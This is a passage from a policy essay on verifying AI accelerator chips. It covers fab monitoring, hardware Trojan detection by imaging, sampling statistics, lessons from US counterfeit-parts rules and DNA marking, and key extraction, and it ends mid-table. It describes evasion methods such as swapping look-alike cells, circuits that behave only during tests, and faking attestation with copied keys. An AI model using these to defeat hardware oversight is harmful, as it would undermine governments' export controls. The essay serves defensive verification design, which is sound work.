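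A die is much easier to smuggle out than a missile. The 600 good dies that a plant could hide by understating its yield by one point would weigh about a kilogram and fit in a lunch box. Even 2 million dies would fit on one lorry. Inspectors would therefore have to search people and bags, and at a leading-edge fab they would see phone chips and other products whose designers have their own secrets. A packaging plant is an easier place to start because accelerators make up a higher share of its output and a finished package is bulkier than a die.

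In-line monitoring puts instruments on the chipmaking machines, or on their power supply, to measure production without relying on the plant's database. A foundry would worry about revealing its process, so the instruments should record as little as possible. A counter that logs only how many wafers enter each lithography machine reveals much less than an instrument that records the machine's settings.

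Procurement monitoring tracks what plants buy, and it works best for machines with few suppliers. ASML, for example, can say where it has delivered each extreme-ultraviolet machine. Monitoring works less well for blank wafers, because fabs use many of them for tests and can claim that a missing wafer was used in one. For fabs that a state has never declared, Baker suggests satellite images and inspections of suspicious sites.

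Dies also need a chain of custody between plants. The fab can seal each box and record the seal number with the identifiers of the dies inside. The packager checks the seal before opening the box, then reads the identifiers on the dies. Baker would add cameras, GPS and guards during transport. Checking seals at this scale is manageable, since the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks about 25,000 a year.

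Seals don't reveal what a packager does after opening the box. *ChipletQuake* (2025) describes a way for one die to sense changes in the package's power wiring, which can reveal tampering with the interposer or a neighbouring die, without additional components. Someone would still have to define a normal reading across millions of slightly different packages.

Inspections are probably affordable. TSMC, Samsung, Intel and the Chinese foundry SMIC each report fewer than 20 modern plants, by Baker's count, while the IAEA conducts about 2,900 inspections a year. Baker's system has at least five layers of defence against hidden chips. Several of these layers would fail together if one state controlled the plant, the guards and the cameras, so foreign inspectors should own some of the instruments.

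These methods are much better at catching missing dies than altered ones, because a camera can't detect a changed dopant. Baker considers inspecting the chipmaking machines to confirm that they build the right features into each chip, but warns that this could be much harder and more disruptive than inspecting the chips.

### Is a feature on the same mask safer?

One reason to build the verification feature into the accelerator's die, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, is that a thief can leave out a separate chiplet but not a circuit printed by the same masks as the rest of the die. A die stolen before key installation would have the circuit but not the key it needs to work, so the designer has to keep the computing cores switched off until the feature has its key and firmware. A separate chiplet could protect against theft almost as well if the cores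 were locked in the same way.

A shared mask is much less reassuring if the foundry itself is the suspect. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a foundry with enough to gain could pay for more masks and alter only part of a batch, so destroying and examining a few chips wouldn't show that the rest were unaltered. It might need to replace only a few masks. In one of the look-alike pairs that Dorschel and colleagues found, one cell holds a wire permanently at 0 and the other holds it at 1. If such a wire controlled whether the chip enforced a rule, swapping that one cell could switch the rule off for a favoured customer.

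If a chip's security circuits are in a separately made part, an attacker has to corrupt a second plant. *2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) puts these circuits in the interposer, which a trusted domestic fab makes on a 65- or 90-nanometre process. Traffic between dies has to cross the interposer, so it can block forbidden memory requests even if a logic die contains a Trojan.

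In a 64-core processor, one version of these checks reduced performance by about 4% on average. The loss could be larger in an accelerator, which moves far more data to and from memory. The interposer also can't monitor calculations that stay inside a die. Because the interposer's manufacturing process is old, many countries could make a replacement interposer without the checks, unless the logic die were designed not to work with it.

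Another drawback of putting the feature on the die is the delay. *Technical Options* estimates that accelerators with the feature would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of design work to displace older ones in frontier AI development. A retrofitted part would be quicker but would need more security in the supply chain.

For export controls, the same mask is the better choice, because the United States mostly trusts TSMC to print the right circuit and worries about smugglers. Rival governments that don't trust the foundry would do better to put a lock on the logic die and the checks in a part made at a plant in another country. The die should run only with that part attached, so defeating the feature would usually mean corrupting plants in two countries.

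## Checking that finished chips contain the feature

A plant can follow every procedure and still ship accelerators in which the feature is missing or useless, so inspectors have to check the finished chips. They need to find out whether the feature is present, whether it works, and whether anything else on the chip defeats it. A chip can pass one check and fail another. For example, Baker and colleagues warn that a root of trust could be present but be a decoy with no working connection to the rest of the chip.

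| What the inspector wants to know | Most useful test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Is the feature present? | Ask for a signed reply, and look for the circuit in an infrared image | The circuit may be a decoy |
| Does it work? | Try to break the rule it enforces | The chip may obey only during tests |
| Does anything defeat it? | Compare the circuit with its design under an electron microscope | The test destroys the chip, and some changes don't show |

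### Testing what the chip does

The cheapest tests only require the inspector to use the chip. A signed reply to a random number shows that a certified key is present. To check that the feature works, the inspector tries to bypass it, for instance by installing unsigned firmware, going back to an old firmware release or connecting 1,001 accelerators when the limit is 1,000.

Aarne and Petrie would also "fuzz" a sample of devices, which means feeding them large amounts of random or malformed input to see whether they misbehave. If the devices are supposed to disable themselves when someone opens them, inspectors should open a few to check that they do. Aarne and Petrie want someone other than the manufacturer to run the tests, and they would assign chips to test sites at random so that a corrupt plant can't direct altered chips to a corrupt tester. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled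 Guarantees* suggests FIPS 140-3, an existing certification for security modules, as a model.

Inspectors can also run challenge-response tests, sending the security circuit random inputs and comparing its outputs with those from a software copy of the design. This finds ordinary faults quickly, but it's a poor way to find a Trojan that acts only on a secret command. If one 64-bit number switched off the cluster limit, an inspector who tried a billion numbers a second for a year would have about a 0.2% chance of hitting it.

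A chip can also be designed to work as required only when someone is testing it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during those tests. A circuit could do the same by detecting a factory tester or a standard sequence of requests. Inspectors can make this harder by testing chips in ordinary servers, at random times and during ordinary work. But they can't try a command they don't know, so they also need to examine the circuit.

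### Looking inside the chip

Infrared light passes through silicon at wavelengths above about 1,000 nanometres. The hardware engineer Andrew Huang (2023) used this in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* to photograph circuits through the back of a chip. The light reflects off the lowest layers of wiring, and an ordinary digital camera with its infrared filter removed can record it. Huang's blog post demonstrates the method with a camera that costs about $180, compared with roughly $1 million for a commercial laser scanner.

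Each pixel in Huang's images covers between 1.1 and 1.9 microns. A logic gate on a 28-nanometre chip is about 0.8 microns tall, so the images can't show individual gates. They show larger blocks, and Huang expects to measure a memory block to within a few rows or columns even on processes below 10 nanometres. An inspector could therefore confirm that a security processor of the right size is in the right place, and that the chip contains no large block that isn't in the design.

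The chip survives inspection and can stay on its circuit board, so the inspector can check the same chip that will run in the data centre. This also covers chips swapped on the way there. NLnet, the foundation that funded Huang's project, notes on its page *Silicon verification* that chips cross the globe several times after leaving the fab.

Huang would combine infrared images with a self-test. A Trojan might include circuitry that fakes the correct answers, so the answers should depend partly on what the chip was doing before the test. The Trojan would then have to store that information too, which takes up space. Huang roughly estimates that on a 28-nanometre chip, storing a few bits would require altering several square microns, enough to change the infrared image. On a finer process, the test would have to cover more information to force a visible change.

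Infrared inspection works only if the packager leaves the back of the die bare, and someone has to remove the heat sink first. In a stacked package, the upper die's wiring hides whatever is underneath. Some new processes, such as Intel's 18A, also put power wiring on the back of the die, which would block much of the view.

**X-rays** pass through the whole package. An ordinary X-ray machine can show a die's size and some of the package's wiring, so it could help an inspector count dies and memory stacks. It shows little about the circuits because silicon is nearly transparent to the X-rays it uses.

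A more powerful technique, X-ray ptychography, can show the pattern of transistors. In 2017, researchers at the Swiss Light Source imaged part of an Intel processor at a resolution of about 15 nanometres, and later work there reached about 4 nanometres. But the samples were specks a few microns across, cut from the chip, and the X-ray source is the size of a building. Only a few such sources exist, so ptychography might settle a dispute about one suspicious spot but can't be used for routine inspection.

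Electron microscopes can show the smallest transistors, but only at the surface, so a laboratory has to grind or etch the chip down to the layer it wants to see. In a stacked package, the laboratory has to separate and prepare each die.

| Method | Finest detail | Time | Cost | Does the chip survive? | Use on current accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared camera | 1–2 microns | Seconds per image | From about $180 | Yes | Large blocks on a die with a bare back |
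| Ordinary X-ray | Outlines of dies | Usually minutes | An industrial X-ray machine | Yes | Counting parts in a package |
| X-ray ptychography | About 4–15 nanometres | Often a day or more per speck | Time at a synchrotron | In principle, though the sharpest images needed cut samples | Small disputed areas |
| Electron microscope | A few nanometres | 1–2 days for 1–2 square millimetres | Millions of dollars for a top machine | No | Individual gates, one die at a time |

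### The Red Team vs. Blue Team experiment

The best public test of electron microscopy for this purpose is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), a German and Belgian study by Puschner, Moos and colleagues. The study used four chips that Moos had designed during a PhD and had manufactured on 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. Nobody could add a Trojan to a finished chip, so the red team changed the design files instead. Deleting a gate from the file, for example, made the chip appear to have an extra one.

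The red team made ten changes at random positions on each chip, four imitating added cells and six imitating replaced cells, for a total of 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. The blue team did not know where the changes were or exactly what to look for.

The blue team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, took thousands of microscope images and joined them. Software then lined up the images with the design file and checked each cell. It looked for added cells by searching for vias, the vertical metal connections between layers, in places where the file showed only filler. It looked for replaced cells by comparing each cell with a reference image of that cell type.

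| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area, square millimetres | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time, hours | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Computing time, hours | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

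The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains that a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells at that size, and suggests that a clean room and a better microscope would help. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, told COMPAMED, a medical technology trade fair, that such a microscope would cost millions of dollars.

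A real Trojan often needs several altered cells, and inspectors only have to find one. If they had a 50% chance of missing each altered cell, a Trojan with five would go undetected only about 3% of the time. But the red team chose its changes at random, whereas an attacker would choose cells that look alike.

Dorschel and colleagues later reanalysed the same images with a method based on the positions of vias. They found all 24 replaced cells, but also got 30, over 5,000, 16 and 91 false alarms on the four chips, listed from the oldest process to the newest. But five of the look-alike pairs in the 28-nanometre cell library had identical via patterns. The backdoor they designed for that process needed only two swaps, and this kind of inspection would very probably miss both.

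Barring look-alike cells from the design would help more than better microscopes, which won't solve the problem alone because the cells themselves are so similar. Doing so added only 0.013% to the area of the 28-nanometre test processor. An attacker could still insert a barred cell, but it would no longer resemble the cell that should be there. A mandate should require designers to check the cell library for look-alikes before they finish the chip, especially on finer processes, where Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse.

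Scale is the other obstacle. One microscope working at the speed the blue team achieved on its 28-nanometre chip would take about three and a half years to image an H100's 814-square-millimetre die. Halving the pixel width to show finer features would quadruple that time. If false alarms occurred at the same rate, a billion cells would produce about 245,000 of them, and checking each for a minute would take two people a year.

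Inspectors can save most of this time by imaging only the security circuit. One square millimetre would take about a day and a half, or six days with the finer pixels. They would also have to follow the circuit's wires into the rest of the chip, or they might approve a decoy. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so Baker and colleagues suggest stripping several copies to different depths and scanning them at the same time. This narrower search could miss a Trojan elsewhere on the die, such as one that reads the device key from the power supply.

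### How many chips to test

Inspectors can't take apart every accelerator, so they have to rely on a sample. If 1% of chips are bad, the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips are all good is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one bad chip, 0.99ⁿ must be 0.05 or less, which requires at least 299 chips.

| Share of chips that are bad | Test catches every bad chip | Test catches 90% | Test catches 50% |
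|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 332 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,328 | 5,990 |

An imperfect test can therefore still work if its mistakes are random. If 1% of chips are bad and the test catches 90% of those, each chip tested has a 0.9% chance of exposing the cheat, and 332 chips are enough. But a test that "catches 90%" might instead always find nine kinds of Trojan and never find a tenth. An attacker who uses the tenth kind will then escape detection however many chips the inspectors examine. Look-alike cells are a problem of this sort, so barring them helps more than enlarging the sample.

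Imaging 299 chips is practical. At a day and a half per chip, ten microscopes could image one square millimetre of each in about seven weeks. If inspectors examined just ten chips, they would have a 95% chance of finding a Trojan only if it was in at least 26% of all the chips.

The chips themselves needn't cost much either. Dies that fail wafer test normally come from the same masks as the good ones, so inspectors could cut up one reject from each of 299 randomly chosen wafers. If the foundry used a second set of masks for some wafers, this should reveal it. It wouldn't reveal a die swapped during packaging, so inspectors would still need to destroy some finished accelerators.

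Aarne and Petrie suggest extensively testing about one in 1,000 finished devices and using the most expensive imaging on only some of those. If an attacker slipped 1,000 bad devices into production, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. The chance would be about 10% with 100 bad devices and 0.1% with one.

Inspectors can therefore easily miss a few bad chips. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 100 bad accelerators among 20 million, they would have to test about 590,000. Whether this matters depends on what the chips are for. A state that wants to train a large model in secret needs thousands of bad chips, but Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device may be enough to steal a powerful model.

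The proposed remedy is to give each customer a random selection of chips, so that an attacker can't arrange to buy the bad ones. This would work well for a plant with many customers buying the same product, but less well for a product like Google's accelerators, nearly all of which go to Google.

Aarne and Petrie expect these layers together to make the factory an unattractive target, even if governments carry them out imperfectly. That seems right for crude changes in many chips, but it is too optimistic for a Trojan that neither functional tests nor imaging can detect. Such a Trojan would pass through every layer, so the attacker would need to corrupt only the person who inserts it.

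### Choosing the chips

The arithmetic works only if every chip has the same chance of selection. Inspectors need a complete list of identifiers, and they should choose from it only after the plant has finished the chips and sealed the record. A plant that knows the selection in advance could make only those chips correctly. A plant could also hand over a different chip with the same number as a selected one, so inspectors should verify each chip's identity before accepting it.

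Neither the inspector nor the plant should control the random numbers that determine which chips are checked. Each can choose a long secret number and publish its hash. Once both hashes are published, they reveal the numbers and combine them to pick the sample. This prevents the plant from steering the result and an inspector from targeting a particular customer.

Baker proposes "tampering detection inspections" that continue after chips leave the plant. Inspectors would name a random sample of chip identifiers, and the operator would have to let them check those chips for tampering. Inspections would take place in warehouses soon after production and later in data centres, with cameras recording between visits.

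Baker recommends random inspections at short notice. In countries that have accepted the IAEA's stricter rules, nuclear inspectors can demand access with two hours' notice or less, compared with 24 hours under the older rules. Operators might still claim that the chips on the list had just left the building, so Baker suggests that warehouses and data centres keep each chip for a minimum period before shipping it on.

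Most checks in a data centre should leave the chip intact. If inspectors need to take one apart, they should pay for it and bring a replacement. The owner will also worry about the AI model stored on it, but high-bandwidth memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, and the owner can keep any permanent storage that is on the board.

### What inspectors need from the designer

Inspectors need to compare microscope images of a chip with its layout file, which gives the position of every shape on the chip. They also need the list of gates that the layout is supposed to implement. They can then check that the chip matches the layout and that the layout matches the gates. Puschner and colleagues assumed that the original layout was trustworthy. If the designer is also a suspect, inspectors have to search the design for backdoors, which Scher and Thiergart expect to take many tests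 during development.

Baker and colleagues note that chip design software may give a different result each time it runs, and that designing one modern chip can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. This makes it harder to use the simpler check of running the software again to see whether it produces the same layout.

A reference chip is a useful supplement. Both sides examine it, seal it and later compare its infrared images or power use with those of other chips. But if the reference chip came from altered masks, it has the same Trojan as the rest. Dorschel and colleagues partly avoid this problem by building a reference from 50 copies of each type of cell on the chip, so that a few altered copies stand out from the majority.

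Designers will resist handing over their layouts, which contain years of work. The easiest concession is to publish only the security circuit. Bellemare calls for "proof of fabrication", a way for outsiders to verify that a chip matches its open design. This would work well for an open circuit such as Caliptra's, provided inspectors can also see how it connects to the rest of the chip.

For the other parts, inspectors may not need the full layout. The Bochum team published reduced, anonymised design files with its images, and Dorschel and colleagues could still run their search on them. The comparison mainly needs the position and type of each cell, which a designer can supply under code names. The comparison doesn't check the wiring in the upper layers, so an attacker who only rerouted wires could go undetected.

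If the designer reveals a different random part of the layout at each inspection, inspectors are unlikely to see the part containing a small Trojan until they have seen most of the layout. For example, if the Trojan sits in one of 1,000 equal squares and inspectors have seen 100 of them, there is a 10% chance that they have seen the right one. To raise that chance to 95%, the designer would have to reveal 95% of the layout.

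A sealed room would protect more of the design. The designer would load the full layout onto a computer with no network connection, the inspectors would load their images, and the computer would release only a list of mismatches. Both sides would examine these together, then destroy the storage drives. Baker and colleagues warn that such a system is only as trustworthy as the equipment it runs on. The two sides could make the equipment more trustworthy by choosing an ordinary computer at random from a shop and running software that both have read.

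The images reveal less than designers may fear, because anyone who buys an accelerator can already photograph its circuits, and TechInsights does so commercially. Baker and colleagues add that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading chip designers' intellectual property. These points won't persuade NVIDIA to publish a layout, but they weaken the case for refusing to let inspectors compare one with the images in a locked room.

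## Tracing parts after sale: what rules against counterfeit electronics show

In May 2012 the US Senate Armed Services Committee reported that counterfeit chips had got into American military aircraft. Congress had already ordered defence contractors to show where their electronic parts came from. Contractors have worked under those rules for more than a decade, and their experience helps show whether similar rules could trace AI accelerators after sale.

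### The Senate's findings

The committee's *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain* (2012) covered purchases in 2009 and 2010. According to AIN's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012), investigators found 1,800 suspected cases involving more than a million parts. They followed 100 of the cases back through the supply chain and traced 70% of the suspect parts to China. IndustryWeek's *Senate Report Reveals Extent of Chinese Counterfeit Parts in Defense Industry* (2012) lists two cargo planes, a Navy helicopter and a surveillance plane among the aircraft affected.

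Military buyers are vulnerable to counterfeits because they need old parts. A weapon may stay in service for over 20 years, long after the chipmaker has stopped producing the chips in it, according to Electronics360's *DNA Marking for Fighting the Fakes*. Buyers then turn to independent distributors, or brokers, who have no contract with the chipmaker. The committee cited a Missile Defense Agency study that rated 60% of 51 such distributors a moderate to high risk for supplying counterfeits. Many counterfeits are real chips that someone has pulled from scrapped equipment, cleaned up and sold as new.

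Companies also reported little of what they found. ERAI's *Counterfeit Part Reporting Trends* (2013), from a firm that runs a private database of suspect parts, notes that the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), the database that contractors and agencies share, received only 271 reports for those two years. That is about 15% of the number of cases the Senate found.

### What contractors have to do

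Section 818 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2012* (2011) told the Defense Department to write the rules, and to count used parts sold as new as counterfeits. The department put the main duties into standard contract clauses. DFARS's *Sources of Electronic Parts* (2023), from the department's purchasing regulations, sets the order in which a contractor must look for a part:

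1. If the part is in production or in stock, the contractor buys it from the original maker, an authorised supplier, or a company that buys only from those two.
2. If not, it can use another supplier that it has vetted under industry standards. The contractor then answers for the part's authenticity, and the government can review its choice.
3. If neither will do, it can buy elsewhere, but it must promptly notify the government and have the part inspected, tested and authenticated.

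A contractor that is neither the maker nor an authorised supplier of a part must be able to trace the part from the original maker to delivery. If it can't, it has to test the part and keep the results.

Larger contractors, generally those with at least $50 million in government contracts, must run a system for detecting and avoiding counterfeits and require their subcontractors to do the same. DFARS's *Contract clauses* (2025) retains this requirement after a November 2025 revision but still excludes contracts reserved for small businesses. Two contractors told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that much of the risk comes from suppliers too small for the requirement to cover directly.

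Anyone in the contracting chain who has reason to suspect a counterfeit must report it to GIDEP within 60 days. Section 818 protects contractors from civil suits over such reports if they made a reasonable effort to find out whether the part was counterfeit.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, supplies the technical detail. Its AS5553 standard, which the Defense Department adopted in 2009, covers companies that build equipment and ranks sources of parts by risk. AS6081 covers independent distributors. SAE later added AS6171, a set of laboratory methods that includes visual inspection, X-rays and electrical tests. Test quality varies, so one contractor began sending samples of defective parts to many laboratories and comparing their results. NASA officials told the Government Accountability Office they lacked confidence in outside laboratories.

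The contractor usually pays for a counterfeit, because section 818 bars it from charging the government for the part or for taking equipment apart to replace it. GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* (2016) describes a narrow exception for a contractor that had an approved detection system, received the part from the government and reported it within 60 days. Someone who knowingly sells dangerous counterfeit military goods can go to prison for up to 20 years, or up to 30 for a second offence.

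### Whether the rules worked

The obvious measure of success is the number of counterfeits that people report, but the available counts disagree wildly.

| Record | Period | Suspected counterfeits |
|---|---|---|
| Senate investigation | 2009–2010 | About 1,800 cases |
| GIDEP | 2009–2010 | 271 reports |
| GIDEP | Fiscal years 2011–2015 | 526 reports |
| A quality database that several defence agencies use | October 2010–August 2015 | 268 reports |
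| ERAI's private database | 2011–2015 | Over 4,000 reports |

GIDEP received about 136 reports a year before the new rules and about 105 a year in the five years after, with most of those in 2011 and 2012. Contractors told GAO that they were finding fewer counterfeits because they had become choosier about distributors. This is plausible, since 88% of the suppliers named in the reports were independent distributors. But the fall could equally mean that people had stopped reporting counterfeits, and GAO found a good deal of evidence for this.

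The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which supplies about 90% of the military's repair parts, had the worst reporting record. It filed nine GIDEP reports in five years. GAO could confirm GIDEP reports for only 10 of the 268 suspected counterfeits in the agencies' own quality database. DLA was responsible for deciding whether to report 148 of the 268, and GAO could match only one of those to a GIDEP report. DLA listed a suspect part only as "nonconforming" until a criminal investigation had confirmed the fraud. That could take five to seven years, too late to warn anyone about to buy from the same broker.

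Some contractors didn't report suspect parts because they doubted that the legal protection would hold if a part turned out to be genuine. Nearly half of the GIDEP reports didn't name the supplier, so other companies couldn't easily check their stock. Agencies withheld 29 of their 43 reports from industry, although industry accounted for 96% of downloads. ERAI and agency officials told GAO that ERAI's count was much larger mainly because it accepts anonymous reports. Some of the gap also comes from commercial cases, and GAO didn't check ERAI's data.

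A better measure would be the share of randomly chosen parts that fail authentication. DLA's laboratories ran 8,925 tests on electronic parts between late 2010 and March 2015 but didn't record which failures looked like counterfeits. A regulator tracing accelerators should run its own random checks from the first year, because it can't tell from voluntary reports alone whether diversion is rising or falling.

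### Marking chips with plant DNA

From November 2012, DLA also required suppliers to mark every microcircuit they sold to it with plant DNA, using a different mark for each supplier. An inspector can make the mark glow under a special light, and a laboratory can swab it to identify the DNA. All the marking material came from Applied DNA Sciences or its licensees.

DNA marking did well in trials. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions for DNA Marking* (2014) reports that a domestic chipmaker marked about 14,000 parts, that an overseas plant marked more than 350,000, and that an independent laboratory tried and failed to defeat the mark.

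Many suppliers refused to mark parts with DNA, even after DLA offered to refund the annual licence fee. AERI's *Distributors No Longer Responsible for DNA Marking of Electronic Components* (2014) puts the cost of preparing for the marking at over $50,000 for each distributor. "A lot of companies stopped supplying for a while," a DLA official said in Breaking Defense's *Plant DNA & Micron Patterns* (2014). The Pentagon was too small a customer to insist, as it was with its trusted supplier programme.

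This may have made the original problem worse. *DNA marking of ICs still causing discontent* (McHale, 2015) quotes Dan Deisz of Rochester Electronics, an authorised supplier, who said that DLA had gone from buying 80% of these parts from authorised suppliers to buying 80% from brokers, and that its costs had doubled in six quarters. His company had lost business to those brokers, so his figures should be treated with some caution, but DLA itself confirms that suppliers left.

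In December 2014 DLA dropped the requirement and began marking the chips itself in Ohio, about 85,000 a year. Applied DNA Sciences' *U.S. Defense Logistics Agency Exercises 1-Year Option Period* (2024) values a later contract for the work at no more than $1.04 million over five years, or roughly $2.45 a chip at that rate, not counting DLA's own staff. The cost was small, but the benefit was also small because a mark that DLA applies on arrival can show only that a chip went through its laboratory, not where the chip had been before.

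The programme then lost its only supplier when Applied DNA Sciences left the tagging business in February 2025, after years of weak and volatile sales. Its customers needed special readers, while rival tags worked with an ordinary smartphone, according to SecuringIndustry's *Applied DNA abandons DNA authentication business*. In April 2026 DLA asked companies, in *Microcircuit Traceability & Counterfeit Mitigation* (2026), for new or alternative ways to trace a chip to its vendor once it is out of its packaging. Any mandate for accelerators should use an open format that several companies can make and read.

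### A chip the size of a grain of sand

In 2014 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched a more ambitious programme called SHIELD. DARPA's *Tiny, Cheap, Foolproof* (2014) called for a "dielet", a chip 0.1 millimetres on each side that would go inside another chip's package and cost less than a penny. Defense One's *DARPA doubles down on anti-counterfeiting program* (2015) reports that Northrop Grumman, SRI International and Draper Laboratory received contracts worth $23.2 million in total.

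By 2018 SRI had a working version. Bernstein, Kane and Lantman (2018), in *SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology*, describe a dielet that TSMC made on its 28-nanometre process and that SRI embedded in a commercial chip's package. The plant writes a secret key into each dielet at wafer test and gives a copy to a server. A check takes one to two seconds:

1. A handheld reader powers the dielet by radio and reads its serial number.
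2. The server looks up the number and sends the dielet a challenge.
3. The dielet encrypts the challenge with its key and sends back the answer. In DARPA's design it also sends data from sensors that can reveal tampering, for example by detecting light.
4. The server repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and compares the results.

A thief who copied the server's keys could make counterfeit dielets that pass the check, much as a thief could clone SIM cards using the key lists that SIM makers send to phone companies. The dielet also has no electrical connection to the chip beside it, so the check shows only that the dielet is genuine. The scheme therefore depends on the dielet breaking when someone tries to move it to another package. An accelerator that signs with a key in its own die avoids both weaknesses.

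DARPA now lists SHIELD as complete and gives no figures for adoption. Route Fifty's *Can DARPA secure the electronics supply chain?* (2019) still described one cent per dielet as a target. In 2016, GAO reported an industry official's warning that success would depend on chipmakers' willingness to install the dielets. Chipmakers had little reason to, since they would bear the cost and mainly protect people who bought from someone else. They also couldn't add dielets to chips they had stopped making, which were the ones that brokers sold.

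These economic obstacles matter much less for accelerators. A penny, or even $2.45, is trivial for a chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars, and if a mandate covered most of the market, suppliers couldn't easily give up those sales to avoid it.

### Why smuggling is a different problem

The defence rules against counterfeits rely on the buyer's cooperation, because a buyer who wants a good part and is sold a bad one suffers if it fails. The buyer of a smuggled accelerator gets the good part they wanted, and doesn't care, or would rather not know, how it got there. That buyer gains from the deception, which harms the exporting government and perhaps an honest seller further up the chain.

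| Tool | Against counterfeits | Against smuggled accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Buying from authorised sellers | Avoids the riskiest sources | Fails if the smuggler is the authorised seller's customer |
| Laboratory tests | Reveal used, altered or copied parts | The chip passes, because it is genuine |
| Proof of authenticity | Exposes a fake | Reassures the smuggler's customer, but also exposes a substitute shown to inspectors |
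| Tracing records | Lead back to the maker | Have to lead forward to the current holder |
| Reports by buyers | Come from the victim | Have to come from someone else |
| Financial liability | Makes contractors buy carefully | Could make sellers choose customers carefully |

Tracing a chip back to its maker can show that it is authentic, but not that its export was allowed. The Malaysian shell company ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and sent them to China after fooling inspectors. A buyer in China who asked for the chips' history could have received valid paperwork leading back to the factory. The defence clause exempts makers and authorised suppliers from its tracing duty because parts that come straight from them are almost certainly authentic, but for export control, their sales are the first ones a regulator needs to see.

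A tracing rule for accelerators should therefore require each seller to record the chip's identifier and the next holder, and require the new holder to confirm receipt. It should cover every resale, loan and disposal. These records wouldn't stop a holder from lying about the next transfer. But if investigators found one of the 2,400 chips in China, they could use its electronic identifier to trace it to the last company that admitted having it, and to identify the other 2,399 chips on the same order.

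Authentication is still useful because inspectors, like military buyers, can be fooled by counterfeit parts. An owner who has sold real accelerators may fill the empty racks with cheap cards in convincing cases. A signed reply from each chip would expose the fakes, and laboratory tests could settle disputed cases. Neither method would reveal a genuine chip running in a building that inspectors don't know about, though a missed location check might show that the chip is no longer where it should be.

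Reporting can still work if it doesn't depend on the buyer. Repair shops, freight companies and data-centre landlords see serial numbers, and most of them gain nothing from smuggling. Like defence contractors, they will fear wrongly accusing a customer. A database could follow GAO's advice to the Pentagon and mark each report as a first suspicion, a case under investigation or a confirmed diversion, so that nobody has to wait years for proof. People should be able to report anonymously, but they should always be asked for the chip's identifier and the seller's name.

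Honest buyers of second-hand accelerators could also check a public list of missing chips, as people check whether a used car is stolen. That would shrink the smuggler's market in countries that enforce the rules, but it wouldn't deter buyers who already expect to run the chips in secret.

Section 818's liability rule may be the most valuable idea to borrow. It makes a large contractor pay even when a small broker deceived it, partly because the broker may be gone by the time anyone notices the counterfeit. In the accelerator trade, the company that disappears is usually the buyer. Fining a shell company that cost a few thousand dollars to register achieves little, so the penalty should fall on the last established seller that failed to check its customer.

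Sellers might respond by refusing honest newcomers. Contractors told GAO that some commercial suppliers may avoid defence work because the rules cost them more than the sales are worth. A refundable deposit would be gentler. Suppose the 2,400 chips cost $30,000 each and the smuggler expected a 20% profit, or $14.4 million. A deposit of more than $6,000 a chip would exceed that profit, so the smuggler would lose money if he couldn't later show the chips to the regulator. At 5% interest, tying up that money would cost an honest start-up with 100 chips about $30,000 a year and a cloud company with 100,000 chips about $30 million. The regulator could waive the deposit for companies that had accounted for their earlier chips and collect it mainly from unknown buyers.

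## Responding when keys are extracted from chips

An owner with false certificates could sell 2,400 accelerators and have an ordinary server answer inspectors in place of the chips. An owner who copied the secret keys out of the chips could do the same without help from the certificate authority. A location check wouldn't expose the server, because it measures the distance to whatever device holds the key.

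An owner can also use an extracted key to lie about a chip he still has. The chip could run altered firmware that ignores a cluster limit while the owner signs a report listing the approved version.

### How the damage grows

| Secret lost | What the thief can fake | What the authority has to revoke |
|---|---|---|
| One chip's key | That chip | One certificate |
| A key shared by a product line | Any chip of that model | Every certificate for the model |
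| The certificate authority's key | Any number of chips, including ones nobody made | Every certificate that depends on that key |

Designers guard the authority's key in hardware security modules, but each device key sits in a machine that someone else owns. In a well-designed scheme, they therefore plan for some device keys to be extracted and ensure that having one doesn't help an attacker find the others.

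Shared secrets can undermine this. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, found that all of AMD's Milan-generation server processors contain the same key for unlocking firmware, so anyone who extracts it from one has it for all of them. A central store of device secrets would be worse. In the essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual infers that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root secrets of the processors they ship, but acknowledges that this is speculation. If that is right, a thief who copied such a store could impersonate every processor whose secrets were in it, without physical access to any of them.

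### What researchers have extracted

The published extractions below are from AMD and Intel server processors rather than accelerators, but the two prove their identity in much the same way. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren, Krachenfels and two co-authors, 2021) describes an attack on AMD's security processor. Three attacks in 2025 targeted the connection between a processor and its memory: Battering RAM, announced by the Belgian university KU Leuven; WireTap; and TEE.fail, summarised in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). A newer attack by Shen and Qin uses only software.

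| Attack | What the researchers obtained | Equipment | Access needed | Vendor's response |
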